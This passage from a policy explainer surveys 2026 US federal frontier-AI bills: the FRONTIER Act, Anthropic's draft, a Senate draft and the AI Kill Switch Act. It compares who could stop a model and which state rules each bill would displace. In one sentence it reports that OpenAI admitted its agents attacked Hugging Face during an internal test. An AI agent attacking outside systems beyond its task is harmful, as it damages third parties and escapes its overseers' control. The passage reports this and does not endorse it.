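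Requiring a court order would also protect companies from political retaliation. The Trump administration had barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want a judge involved, and it also had a commercial interest in the result. The FRONTIER Act offers some of the same protection by letting federal officials restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders.

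Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its draft is consistent with that statement only if the draft counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

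Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, another requirement that SB 1047 contained and SB 53 left out. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

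Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill would probably not have applied to that attack. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the attack involved an unreleased model and began in an internal test.

| Proposal | Main additions to the framework duty | Who could stop a model | State rules it would displace |
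|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Compliance audits, outside judgments of adequacy, minimum standards for frameworks | Commerce Secretary | Risk disclosure, outside checks and approvals, incident reporting |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | The government, subject to a court challenge | AI laws, to an extent not yet public |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators, whistleblower protection | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Risk disclosure, outside checks, incident reporting |
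| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security | None reported |

The powers to stop a model come closest to licensing, but none of these proposals is known to require a permit for every release. The American AI Security Act would make government review mandatory, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development.

### After the November elections

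Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January, when any bills the old Congress has not passed will expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but Trahan was already rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

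A bill that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal standards now looks unlikely to pass the House. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, would reject such a bill. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum federal standards and let states go further. He still wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the current Congress ends.

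Trump could veto a bill that set a federal floor. To override him, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted. The bill would normally need 60 Senate votes just to reach his desk, four more than the Democrats have, and Republicans could demand stronger preemption in exchange for the missing votes.

Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that Schruers questioned how comprehensive any federal law would be. Meanwhile, states can still build on the template. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session, and legislators there are considering whether to require outside audits.
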